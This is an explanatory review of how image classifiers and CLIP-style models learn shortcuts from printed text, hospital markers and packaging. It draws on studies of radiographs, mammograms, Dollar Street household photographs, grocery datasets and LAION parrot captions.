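
The more the hospital revealed about the label, the better the network did inside and the worse it did outside.

### What the metal token contributed

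A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH radiographs and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of NIH radiographs often highlighted the corners, particularly the metal token.

The network could also recognize the hospital by signs other than the token. When the researchers divided the network's last layer into a grid of 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify an NIH radiograph with at least 95% certainty. Each region also receives information from surrounding parts of the image, so some may have detected a token outside their own area. But Zech and colleagues think that the way hospitals take, process and compress images also leaves subtler traces.

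The same problem arose within Mount Sinai. A network could tell whether each radiograph came from the wards or the emergency department without a single error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images had distinctive text and were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images afterwards.

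Later papers have claimed more about the token than the experiment showed. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* describes a pneumonia network that relied on hospital watermarks instead of the lungs, but the heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, not from one that detected pneumonia. Zech and colleagues did not report erasing the token or moving it to another radiograph, so their study shows that the hospital was a shortcut but not how much the token contributed.

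### COVID-19 radiographs from separate sources

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on radiographs. They often took the images of infected patients from one source and the rest from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021).

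Their first dataset combined the NIH radiographs, as examples without COVID-19, with 408 radiographs collected from scientific papers and websites. Their second dataset drew all its images from one region of Spain, which made it seem fairer, but the images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while those with it came from several hospitals and a later period.

The networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the datasets they had trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over chance.

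The fall could have occurred because images in scientific papers tend to show clear signs of disease, whereas some of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps nothing visible on the radiograph. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The fall persisted, including with simpler networks.

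### Finding the markers and swapping them

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, whose style differed between the sources, and arrows, which appeared only in the collection from papers and websites. Clark and colleagues later found that heatmaps can highlight lettering that a network does not use, so the highlighting was only a reason to investigate further.

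DeGrave and colleagues also trained two networks to edit radiographs. One made images without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and the other did the reverse. Further networks were trained to distinguish the edited images from real ones, which pushed the editing networks to change whatever differed between the two groups. The editing networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a genuine sign of disease, but they also often added or removed side markers and annotations. These edits show which differences exist in the data, but not how much a particular classifier uses each of them.

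The researchers then took one radiograph with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped their side markers. They report the results in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of COVID-19, where 0 means even odds. Converted to probabilities, the changes were:

| Radiograph | Original log odds | After the swap | Original probability | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19 | 10.00 | 4.37 | above 99.99% | about 99% |
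| Without COVID-19 | −13.86 | −0.01 | about one in a million | just under 50% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no random swap lowered the first score as much as the marker swap did, and that only four raised the second as much. Random swaps rarely add bright lettering where there was none, so the control does not rule out an effect of lettering in general. But both images had a marker before and after the swap, and the scores moved in opposite directions, so the style of the marker must have mattered.

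The swap isolates the effect of the text much better than anything in the pneumonia study. Still, it covers only one pair of images, and neither answer would have changed with a cut-off of 50%. It shows that the marker could change the score greatly, but not how many diagnoses depended on it.

The researchers tested patient position in a similar way. In radiographs of patients with COVID-19, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the image. When the researchers moved the shoulders up to the corners in the radiograph of a patient without COVID-19, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by about 6.5, though the network's predicted probability was still below 1%. Erasing every letter would therefore have left patient position as a shortcut.

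### Planted symbols and an AUC near 0

A planted mark avoids this confusion because researchers can add it without changing the patient, the machine or the hospital. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* used a different symbol for each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

The researchers added symbols to 90% of the training radiographs. Nine in ten of these images had the symbols for the findings that were present, and the rest had the symbols for those that were absent. An ordinary convolutional network learned to predict the findings directly. A second network learned as CLIP does, by matching radiographs to the text of their medical reports. The researchers then trained both further on a small set of unmarked radiographs from CheXpert, a large public collection.

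The test used 234 other CheXpert radiographs. In one version, the symbol for a finding appeared on every image with that finding. In another, it appeared on every image without it. The average AUCs were:

| Network | No symbols | Symbols agree with the findings | Symbols disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained without symbols | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Convolutional, trained with symbols | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
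| CLIP-trained, without symbols | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| CLIP-trained, with symbols | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.012 means that a radiograph with the finding outranked one without it in only about 1% of pairs. Guessing would give 0.5, and reversing the network's ranking would give 0.988. The network was still separating the two groups almost perfectly, but it was using the symbols, which now indicated the wrong group.

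The same network scored 0.814 on radiographs without symbols. Testing it only on these would have shown a modest loss of performance, but not how badly a symbol could distort its predictions.

The CLIP-trained network relied less on the symbols, and the paper suggests that matching images to detailed reports weakens the link between a symbol and a finding. But before the extra training on clean radiographs, this network also did badly when the symbols disagreed with the findings, with an AUC of 0.165, compared with 0.001 for the convolutional network.

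The extra training also differed between the two networks. The convolutional network kept the last layer it had learned from marked images. Clean images contain no symbols, so training on them could not directly correct what that layer had learned about symbols. The CLIP-trained network got a new last layer trained only on clean images. This may explain some of the difference between 0.648 and 0.012, and giving both networks a new last layer would have made the comparison fairer.

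The marks were symbols, not words, so the experiment did not test whether either network could read. It isolated the effect of a mark very well, but the link between mark and finding was probably stronger than in ordinary hospital data, as the paper acknowledges.

Text that isn't correlated with the answer seems to do much less harm. Kodali and Berleant added text to medical images used by a system that answers questions about them. The system's answers scored 0.56 on how well their wording matched the correct answers, with or without the added text. The researchers conclude that hospitals can add text without seriously reducing performance. This may hold for text that only covers part of an image, but their experiment was not designed to test text that predicts a diagnosis.

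### Mammograms with the breast removed

In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues erased the breast from mammograms, left only the burned-in view markers, and trained a network to predict cancer from these images. The network reached an AUC of 0.691 on data from an American hospital and 0.542 on British data.

In the American training data, cancer was present in 2.6% of images without markers and 1.2% of those with them, so a missing marker was evidence of cancer. In the British data, the difference was proportionally smaller and in the opposite direction, at 17.7% without markers and 20.4% with them. A network that learned the American pattern would be slightly misled on the British images.

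This test shows that the markers contain information about cancer, but not how much a network would use them if the image also included the breast, which provides better evidence.

Tsue and colleagues then removed all markings outside the breast and trained a new network on both countries' data. It scored 0.945 on the pooled test, but 0.838 on the American part and 0.892 on the British part. As in the pneumonia study, the pooled score was higher because 0.9% of the American screening exams in the test showed cancer, compared with 31.4% of the British ones. A separate network could tell the two sources apart with an AUC of 0.954.

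Removing the writing therefore did not remove the shortcut. Training on equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers from each country helped more. The scores rose to 0.861 on the American data and 0.918 on the British data, while the misleading pooled score fell to 0.920.

### When writing and scanner cannot be separated

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real data while studying MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. They used radiographs from a Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. In the training data, 0.64% of images from one scanner showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.08% from the other. Images from the second scanner also had an "R" in the corner.

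Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the outputs of successive layers of MedCLIP. Earlier work with artificial cues had found that noise across the whole image affects early layers, while a mark in one place affects later ones. For collapsed lungs, the classifiers' confidence rose in the early layers, which would fit scanner noise. But the test set had only four collapsed lungs from the scanner with the "R", and they concluded that they could not tell whether the model was using the noise or the "R". Erasing the "R" and rerunning the test would be a more direct way to find out.

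Image processing can create a shortcut even when an image contains no text. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested collections of COVID-19 radiographs for differences in sharpness and contrast. In COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, both differed between patients with and without the disease. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed neither difference.

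### Masking and outside testing in recent work

Masking requires software that can find the writing, and such software can fail on images from other sources. *BUSClean* (2024) describes a program that checks breast ultrasound images for text and for calipers, the small marks that staff place at the edges of a lump to measure it. Calipers are a potential shortcut because they show that someone has already found a lump worth measuring. The program detected 96.7% of images with calipers in its internal test but only 43.3% in a separate dataset, where it also missed 15 of the 132 images with text.

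Developers may also want to keep the text because it helps them sort images. *Ultrasound-Based Prediction of Cirrhosis Decompensation Using Large-Scale Computer Vision Models* (2026), a study of liver disease, used OCR to read the organ names on ultrasound images and filter out irrelevant images. This is sensible, but it does not remove the names from the images that are kept.

Researchers also continue to test classifiers on images from other hospitals. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) trained two networks on NIH radiographs and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. These examples show that researchers use both precautions, but not that either has become routine, and the images in the MedCLIP study still had the "R".

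A lower score at another hospital does not by itself show that a network relied on printed text, because scores can also fall within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that the AUC of a COVID-19 network fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of radiographs from the same institution.

A good score on another dataset does not rule out a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in shoulder position was present in both of their datasets, so it may have contributed even to the reduced scores of 0.76 and 0.70. Similarly, if two hospitals print "portable" on radiographs taken at the bedside, where patients are often sicker, a network that relies on the word could score well at both.

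## Household goods with and without their packaging

Shops sell most soap, spices and medicines in printed packages, but people often keep them at home without the package. A classifier trained on pictures of packages may fail on the goods alone. The best-known evidence is a photograph of bare soap from Nepal that six image-recognition systems labelled as food. The systems may have relied on printed text as a shortcut, but the photograph also differed from a typical product picture in many other ways, and the main studies of household goods did not separate the effect of missing text from the effects of these other differences.

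### How packaging enters the training data

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) explains that developers have built most public image collections by searching sites such as Flickr for pictures tagged with English words from a list. A search for "soap" presumably finds many pictures from shops and manufacturers, who photograph what they sell, usually with the brand name facing the camera. Anyone checking the results has no reason to reject a picture of a wrapped bar, because "soap" is a correct label for it.

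The same view of a package can also recur many times. Jund, Abdo and colleagues (2016) note in *The Freiburg Groceries Dataset* that grocery shops' websites typically show only one or two views of each item.

In pictures of packaged goods, the label, container and contents tend to appear together, though the contents may not be visible at all. A held-out test on similar pictures can't show which of the three a classifier relies on. This account is plausible, but it is an inference from how developers gather pictures, not from a count of training pictures that show packages.

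The list of classes can also favour containers. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) matched household items with the closest ImageNet classes. It paired hand and body soap with "soap dispenser", salt with "salt shaker" and drinking water with "water bottle". A classifier limited to these classes cannot label a bare bar "soap", and the scoring would accept "soap dispenser" even with no dispenser in the picture. Before testing a classifier on unpackaged goods, one should check that its classes include a correct label for them.

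### Six systems tested on Dollar Street

The household items in that comparison come from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. DeVries and colleagues used a version with 135 item classes from 264 homes in 54 countries. They removed abstract classes, such as "most loved item", and kept 117.

Five of the six systems tested were commercial ones from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, in their February 2019 versions. The sixth was a ResNet-101 network trained on Tencent ML Images, a public image collection.

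Each system ranked its guesses for each photograph, and people judged whether any of the first five matched the item. Top-five accuracy is the share of photographs with a match. This is a generous measure, since a system can succeed even if four of the five guesses are wrong. All the judges were in the United States, but the researchers looked at examples and thought this had very little effect.

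The researchers then grouped the photographs by household income, adjusted for local prices, with about 2,400 photographs in each group. Average accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with less than $50 a month than for homes with more than $3,500. In the paper's introduction, they mistakenly write that the error rate, rather than the accuracy, was lower in the poorest homes.

All six systems did worse on the poorer homes. Accuracy was also about 15 points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso.

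### The soap and spice photographs

The paper includes two photographs of soap, one from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month and one from a British home with $1,890. Silicon Republic, a technology news site, described the first as bars of soap on a dirty surface and the second as a plastic pump for liquid soap in a tiled bathroom. The commercial systems made these guesses:

| System | Soap in Nepal | Soap in Britain |
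|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | food, cheese, bread, cake, sandwich | toilet, design, art, sink |
| Clarifai | food, wood, cooking, delicious, healthy | people, faucet, healthcare, lavatory, wash closet |
| Google | food, dish, cuisine, comfort food, spam | product, liquid, water, fluid, bathroom accessory |
| Amazon | food, confectionery, sweets, burger | sink, indoors, bottle, sink faucet |
| IBM Watson | food, food product, turmeric, seasoning | gas tank, storage tank, toiletry, dispenser, soap dispenser |

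All five ranked "food" first for the Nepalese soap, as did the ResNet-101 network. Azure's second label was "cheese", the same label the word rule in the invented example gave to unwrapped soap. But the missing words may not have caused Azure's mistake, since a pale block on a kitchen surface can look like cheese to a person too.

The systems also did poorly on the British photograph. Soap appears only in Watson's last guess. The other four systems mostly named the room, its fittings or a liquid, so they seem to have recognised a bathroom more than a bottle of soap. None of the guesses suggests that the systems used any writing on the bottle.

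The paper makes a similar comparison for spices. For a photograph from the Philippines, Azure and Amazon returned "beer" and Google returned "plastic bottle", so the spices were probably in bottles. Bottles often hold drinks, so their shape could have caused the errors whether or not the bottles had labels. For a photograph of spices in an American home, Google and the ResNet-101 network returned "spice rack", but Watson's results included "paint".

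By a generous count, two of the six systems came close to the right answer on each photograph of spices. Watson and the ResNet-101 network suggested condiments for the Philippine one. The spice photographs are therefore a weak illustration of the gap between rich and poor homes. The evidence for that gap comes from thousands of photographs, so it is much better established than any explanation based on these four.

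### Why the income gap does not isolate the text

The two soap photographs differ in the soap's form, the container, the room, the surface and the country. DeVries and colleagues attribute the overall gap mainly to items that look different from home to home, such as dish soap, and to items in unusual places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. They grouped the photographs by income and country, but not by whether an item was packaged or had visible writing.

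An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 80% of the soap photographs from rich homes show a package, compared with 40% of those from poor homes. A classifier recognises 90% of packaged soap and 65% of bare soap, regardless of the home. Its accuracy is then:

rich homes: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%

poor homes: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 65% = 75%

Packaging could explain the whole 10-point gap between rich and poor homes, but so could the room in which the soap was photographed. Suppose that packaging makes no difference and that the classifier recognises 90% of soap in bathrooms and 65% of soap elsewhere. If 80% of the photographs from rich homes and 40% of those from poor homes show bathrooms, the accuracies are again 85% and 75%, so we can't tell from the income figures which explanation is right.

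Researchers could label each photograph for packaging and room, then compare packaged and bare soap in bathrooms only. This would rule out the room as an alternative explanation, but a bottle of liquid soap would still differ in shape from a bar. Isolating the effect of the lettering would require comparing the same container with and without it.

### Which differences go with mistakes

*Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) examined the visual differences in more detail, using about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs. For each class, the researchers chose three typical photographs, usually those that a ResNet-50 network had classified correctly with the greatest confidence. Annotators then compared each remaining photograph with these three and marked how it differed, using a list of 16 factors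 such as colour, shape, texture and background.

The researchers measured how closely each factor was associated with a model's mistakes:

error ratio = (P(factor | mistake) − P(factor)) / P(factor)

Suppose annotators marked texture on 10% of all photographs but on 27% of the misclassified ones. The error ratio is (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.10 = 1.7, so texture is 2.7 times as common among the mistakes as overall. A ratio of 0 would mean that it is equally common in both.

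For photographs from low-income homes, the ratios showing how strongly each factor was associated with a CLIP model's mistakes were 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for an object blocking the view, and 0.9 for dark lighting. For high-income homes, the factor most associated with mistakes was the item looking small in the picture, with a ratio of 2.8. Annotators marked texture on 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, compared with 2.0% from high-income homes.

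None of the 16 factors is writing or packaging. An annotator who compared a bare bar with a wrapped one might have marked its colour, pattern, shape or texture, so some of these results could partly reflect packaging. The annotators also wrote short explanations of the differences, which the researchers published with the other annotations. Searching these explanations for words such as "wrapper", "bottle" and "label" would be a quick first check.

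Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of these associations is not causal. They provide somewhat better evidence for texture by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on it. On photographs from low-income households marked for texture, top-five accuracy was 25.2% for the ordinary network and 29.3% for the one trained to rely less on texture. This comparison doesn't show that lettering had any effect.

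They also tested several kinds of model on the three income groups. The top-five accuracies included:

| Model | High income | Middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 92.6% | 83.4% | 66.9% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-21k | 86.5% | 77.4% | 58.4% |
| ViT trained on ImageNet-21k | 88.3% | 79.9% | 61.3% |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. The gaps in the table are between 22 and 28 points, but they are not evidence that models had become less fair since 2019, because Gustafson and colleagues used different classes and income groups and scored the guesses by class names instead of asking people to judge them.

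### Leaves, clay pots and toilet paper

Some of the gap arises because Dollar Street labels objects by how the family uses them, so a household's "refrigerator" may be a clay pot that keeps food cool. In the study by Gustafson and colleagues, annotators disputed the labels of 2,476 photographs. A second group judged these photographs and rejected the label 88.4% of the time for toilet paper and 83.5% for refrigerators. A model's answer may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from the label.

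In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used CLIP to score how well every Dollar Street photograph matched each item's name. For an item with 100 photographs, recall was the share of them that ranked among the 100 highest-scoring photographs. Toilet paper was an extreme case, with a recall of 86.5% in the richest quarter of the data and 7.3% in the poorest.

The photographs labelled "toilet paper" include leaves, grass, newspaper and water. Nwatu and colleagues say they chose these examples to show how varied household items can be, and that one would expect CLIP to do badly on them. The low recall therefore reflects both what people use and how well CLIP recognises it.

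Toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks are among the ten classes with the largest accuracy gaps between income groups in the study by Gustafson and colleagues. A toilet roll in use usually has no lettering, and neither do the other three. A missing label therefore can't account for these gaps, even if it matters a good deal for soap or medicine.

*The Dollar Street Dataset* reports that training on its more varied photographs can improve the classification of household items from lower-income homes. Pictures of unpackaged goods would weaken the link between packaging and object class. But they also add unfamiliar rooms, materials and homemade objects, so the improvement doesn't show that packaging was the problem.

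These Dollar Street results are good evidence that such failures occurred, but they come from systems available by 2023, so they don't measure how often a current model would mistake bare soap for food.

### What classifiers learn from grocery packages

Grocery photographs are closer to the question because most of the objects in them are packages. Jund and colleagues took 4,947 photographs of 25 classes of groceries, such as flour, cereal and juice, in shops, flats and offices in Freiburg, Germany. The photographs covered a wide range of brands and package designs. They retrained the last three layers of a network already trained on other images, using four fifths of the photographs, and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy over five such splits was 78.9%.

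The network often labelled plain white packages as flour. It also confused some cereal boxes with juice because they had pictures of fruit, which usually appear on juice cartons. The network had learned what the packages in each class tend to look like, and it could make both mistakes without using the printed text. The researchers had also shrunk the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, so the small print was probably illegible.

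This is evidence of a packaging shortcut, but not necessarily of a text shortcut. If someone covered the words on a cereal box but left the picture of fruit visible, the network might still label it "juice". Its accuracy is also weak evidence of how well it recognises unpackaged food. In this collection, the images labelled "flour" in practice show packets of flour, so a network could do well without recognising flour in a bowl.

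*A Hierarchical Grocery Store Image Dataset with Visual and Semantic Labels* (Klasson, Zhang and Kjellström, 2019) describes 5,125 photographs, taken in 18 shops, of unpackaged fruit and vegetables as well as cartons of milk, juice and yogurt. It divides them into 81 detailed classes, such as different kinds of apple, to help develop shopping aids for people with visual impairments.

The split between training and test photographs kept all the photographs of one class from one shop in the same set, so a network could not use that shop's lighting or shelves to recognise the class in the test. This is a better test than a random split, but it does not remove packaging as a cue, because a brand of milk, for example, usually comes in the same carton in every shop.

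Comparing accuracy on loose apples with accuracy on milk cartons would not isolate the effect of packaging either, because apples and milk differ in other ways. A fairer comparison would use the same goods with and without their packages, or the same packages with and without their labels. None of these studies did this.

The closest evidence comes from Neuhaus and colleagues, who found that a beer label without a bottle can be enough for a network to classify an image as "beer bottle". This does not show that a classifier needs the label, which the mistake with the Nepalese soap might suggest.

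### Product identification for blind people

People who are blind or have low vision often photograph products to find out what they are. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 such people who used AI tools to describe images. About two thirds said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a food label or to identify toiletries or an unknown item at home. More than 45% said the same about medicine labels.

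The researchers then tested four vision-language models, which can write a description from a picture and an instruction. The test used 1,859 photographs that blind people had taken of products. A description counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "beans" was not enough for a can of light red kidney beans.

| Model | Clear photographs | Photographs with quality problems |
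|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.4% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.3% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 87.1% | 36.4% |

The main problems with the photographs were blur, framing that cut off part of the product, and rotation. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 69.3% on photographs with more than one of these problems. Such photographs are common in practice, and people could describe all of those in the test.

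Garg and colleagues also looked at packages with a large panel of text, such as a nutrition table or cooking instructions. They used logistic regression to estimate how each property of a photograph changes the odds of a correct description. For GPT-4.1, their coefficients give a 97% chance of a correct description when the photograph is clear and has no text panel. Blur alone lowers this to 82%, and a text panel alone lowers it to 96%.

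Blur did far more harm than extra text. The researchers had kept only photographs in which people had noticed text, because they used text as a sign that the picture showed a product, so this was not a comparison of labelled and unlabelled products. GPT-4.1's high score on clear photographs shows that it was good at identifying labelled goods, but not how well it would identify unlabelled ones.

Blur hides shapes as well as letters, so its effect doesn't show whether the models relied on text either. Individual mistakes suggest that they relied heavily on what they could read. On a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends sweets, Llama got the large brand name roughly right but missed the smaller words. Molmo identified a carton of O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic. Garg and colleagues attribute this mistake to the word "organics", since the two brands' packages look completely different.

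Pictures and colours may have contributed to other mistakes. Gemini described a blurred can of Great Value kidney beans as Dole strawberries in syrup. Kidney beans and strawberries are both small and red, so the model may have misread the picture on the can as well as the words.

### When the label is the right evidence

One survey respondent described an AI tool that had identified canned pears as canned peaches. Her husband was severely allergic to peaches. The label is the best evidence of what a closed can contains, so a tool that ignored it would be useless for identifying canned food. Klasson and colleagues make the same point about cartons of milk, juice and yogurt, which a shopper can tell apart only by sight.

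Tests for spurious correlations do not always treat printed labels consistently. One public benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about photographs. In one question, the photograph shows a round cosmetic container on a marble-like surface, and the task is to choose the feature that best indicates what the object is. The correct answer is the branding, and the wrong answers are the round shape, the shiny surface and the background. For a pepper container, the correct answer is the pepper label.

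But for a snack in a red box, where the correct answer is the snack-sized pieces, the same benchmark lists the text on the box as a spurious feature. It also lists the cylindrical shape of the pepper container as both a core and a spurious feature. A model's score on such questions partly measures whether its answers match these choices, so it doesn't reliably show whether the model depends too much on labels.

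Whether a classifier should rely on printed text depends on the answer it has to give, as in the earlier example of telling two brands of soap apart. The label on a closed pot is good evidence for the answer "pepper", but a classifier should also recognise peppercorns in a bowl.

Users of a product-identification tool want it to read the label on a can of peaches, but they may also ask it about an unwrapped bar of soap or a jar whose label has come off. High accuracy on labelled products doesn't guarantee that the tool can identify unlabelled ones, so developers need to test those separately.

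## Web photographs whose captions repeat the words in them

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from web images and their captions instead of class labels. Around half of these images contain writing, and the caption often repeats it. The caption of a book cover, for example, may be just the title. A model can match the image to its caption by reading the cover, without recognising anything else in the picture.

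Researchers have tried several ways of excluding image-caption pairs from the training data when the caption repeats words that appear in the image. Models trained on the remaining pairs are usually better at recognising objects, but there is evidence that they are worse at tasks that require reading.

### How CLIP learns from captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. Radford, Kim and colleagues looked for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 search terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

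CLIP has two networks. One converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other converts a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In each training step, the networks process a batch of 32,768 pairs and compare every image with every caption. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity of image i and caption j, so that sᵢᵢ is the similarity of a true pair. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is:

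pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/T)

qᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/T)

loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ (ln pᵢ + ln qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image i, and qᵢ is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The temperature T controls how much a difference in similarity changes these probabilities. It starts at 0.07 and changes during training.

To lower the loss, the networks have to learn something that links an image to its own caption and not to the other captions in the batch. That link can be an object or a printed word, because the loss formula doesn't depend on which it is.

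After training, CLIP can classify images without further examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of soap" and "a photo of cheese", and CLIP chooses the one most similar to the image.

### Why reading lowers the loss

Suppose a batch has three images of similar white soap packets with the words "Rose", "Cedar" and "Linen" on them. The captions are "Rose soap", "Cedar soap" and "Linen soap". A model that recognises soap but can't read might give all nine image-caption pairs a similarity of 0.3. Each probability is then 1/3, and the loss is ln 3, or about 1.10.

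Now suppose the model learns to match the printed words with the captions, which raises the similarity of the true pairs to 0.5:

| Packet | "Rose soap" | "Cedar soap" | "Linen soap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cedar | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Linen | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With T = 0.1, the probability of each correct match is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 2e³), or about 0.79, and the loss falls to 0.24.

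Reading the printed words helps the model less if the images show different things. Suppose they show a dog, a boat and a bar of soap, and the model already gives each image and its own caption a similarity of 0.5 because it recognises the objects. If reading raises this to 0.6, the loss falls only from 0.24 to 0.09. If the captions don't repeat the printed words, reading them may not help at all.

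A batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs probably includes many similar products, and the words printed on them may be the easiest way to tell them apart. Using a printed name is legitimate when matching photographs to captions or distinguishing two brands of soap, but it is a shortcut when the task is to recognise soap in general. Radford and colleagues list OCR among the tasks CLIP learned, but later researchers have described the same ability as a bias.

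### Text in two billion web images

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat the words in images. They ran OCR software on the images in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, and compared the words it found with the words in each caption. They call a caption a parrot caption if it repeats at least one word from its image.

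The software found text in 54.6% of the images. It found at least one word from the caption in 33.4% of all images, or 61.2% of those with text. The paper's introduction puts the share of captions that repeat a word from the image at over 90%, but this does not match the paper's counts.

About 15% of all the words in the captions also appeared in the images, or 30% allowing for small differences in spelling. The true share may lie between the two, because exact matching misses words that the software misread and looser matching can pair different words with similar spellings.

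The way LAION's developers selected the pairs may have increased the repetition. They used OpenAI's CLIP to score how similar each image was to its caption and dropped pairs below 0.28. If CLIP gives higher scores to captions that repeat printed words, this filter favours them. Lin and colleagues also checked Conceptual 12M, a smaller collection whose developers selected images by fixed rules instead of CLIP scores. There, 37% of the images had text, and only 6% of the caption words appeared in the images. This is consistent with the filter increasing repetition, though the two collections may differ for other reasons too.

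### Erasing the text

To find out how much the words affected CLIP's scores, Lin and colleagues erased them and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they erased areas with the shape of text from other images. The average similarity of the images to their captions was:

| Images | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text | 0.336 |
| With all text erased | 0.297 |
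| Control for erasing all text | 0.326 |
| With only the caption's words erased | 0.299 |
| Control for erasing the caption's words | 0.334 |

The controls show that most of the drop came from losing the text rather than from damage to the image. Erasing only the words that the caption repeated had almost as much effect as erasing all the text, so the specific words must have mattered, not just the presence of text.

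The fall from 0.336 to 0.297 is larger than it looks because LAION's scores cover a narrow range. Images with their text erased also scored well below images that never had text. The average still stayed above the cut-off of 0.28, so many of these pairs might have entered LAION-2B even without the text.

Some scores rose when the researchers erased the text. One of their examples is a bag with the name "Emily" on it. The name doesn't help match the picture to a caption about the bag.

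### Training on selected pairs

Lin and colleagues then trained new CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B and tested them on ImageNet by zero-shot classification. The results for models with a ResNet-50 image network were:

| Training pairs | Number | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 12 million | 36.0% |
| No text in the image | 12 million | 40.9% |
| Text in every image | 12 million | 12.9% |
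| Random sample | 3 million | 20.4% |
| Text in every image, but none of the caption's words | 3 million | 19.3% |
| At least 30% of the caption's words in the image | 3 million | 3.1% |
| All of the caption's words in the image | 3 million | 1.2% |

The model trained on images whose captions did not repeat the text in them was almost as accurate as the one trained on a random sample, but accuracy collapsed when the captions repeated much of the text. This is expected from the loss formula, since reading the text lowers the loss only if it helps match images with captions.

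The low scores may also be due to the kinds of images in the training set. Images whose captions repeat their text are often posters, book covers, advertisements or slides, so a model trained only on them gets fewer ordinary photographs of animals and objects. It would do badly on ImageNet even if it had not learned to recognize text. Training another model on the same images with the text erased would have helped to separate these explanations.

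The experiments also showed that pairs with high CLIP scores can be poor training data. Lin and colleagues selected three million pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 when they erased the text in the image. These pairs averaged a very high 0.376 before the erasure, but the model trained on them classified only 0.9% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. Pairs whose score rose after the erasure had averaged 0.319, and the model trained on them classified 18.1% correctly.

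### Dropping or blurring the text

The simplest remedy is to drop every image that contains text. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested this at Apple on 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, of which about 40% had text in the image. Dropping those pairs left 0.7 billion. They also tried keeping all the images but blurring the text until people could not read it. For comparison, they trained one model on all the original pairs and one on a random 0.7 billion of them.

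All four models had the same design and the same number of training steps, about 11 billion examples in total, so the models with fewer pairs went through them more often. Their zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.66% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.18% |
| 0.7 billion without text | 70.77% |
| 1.1 billion with text blurred | 68.34% |

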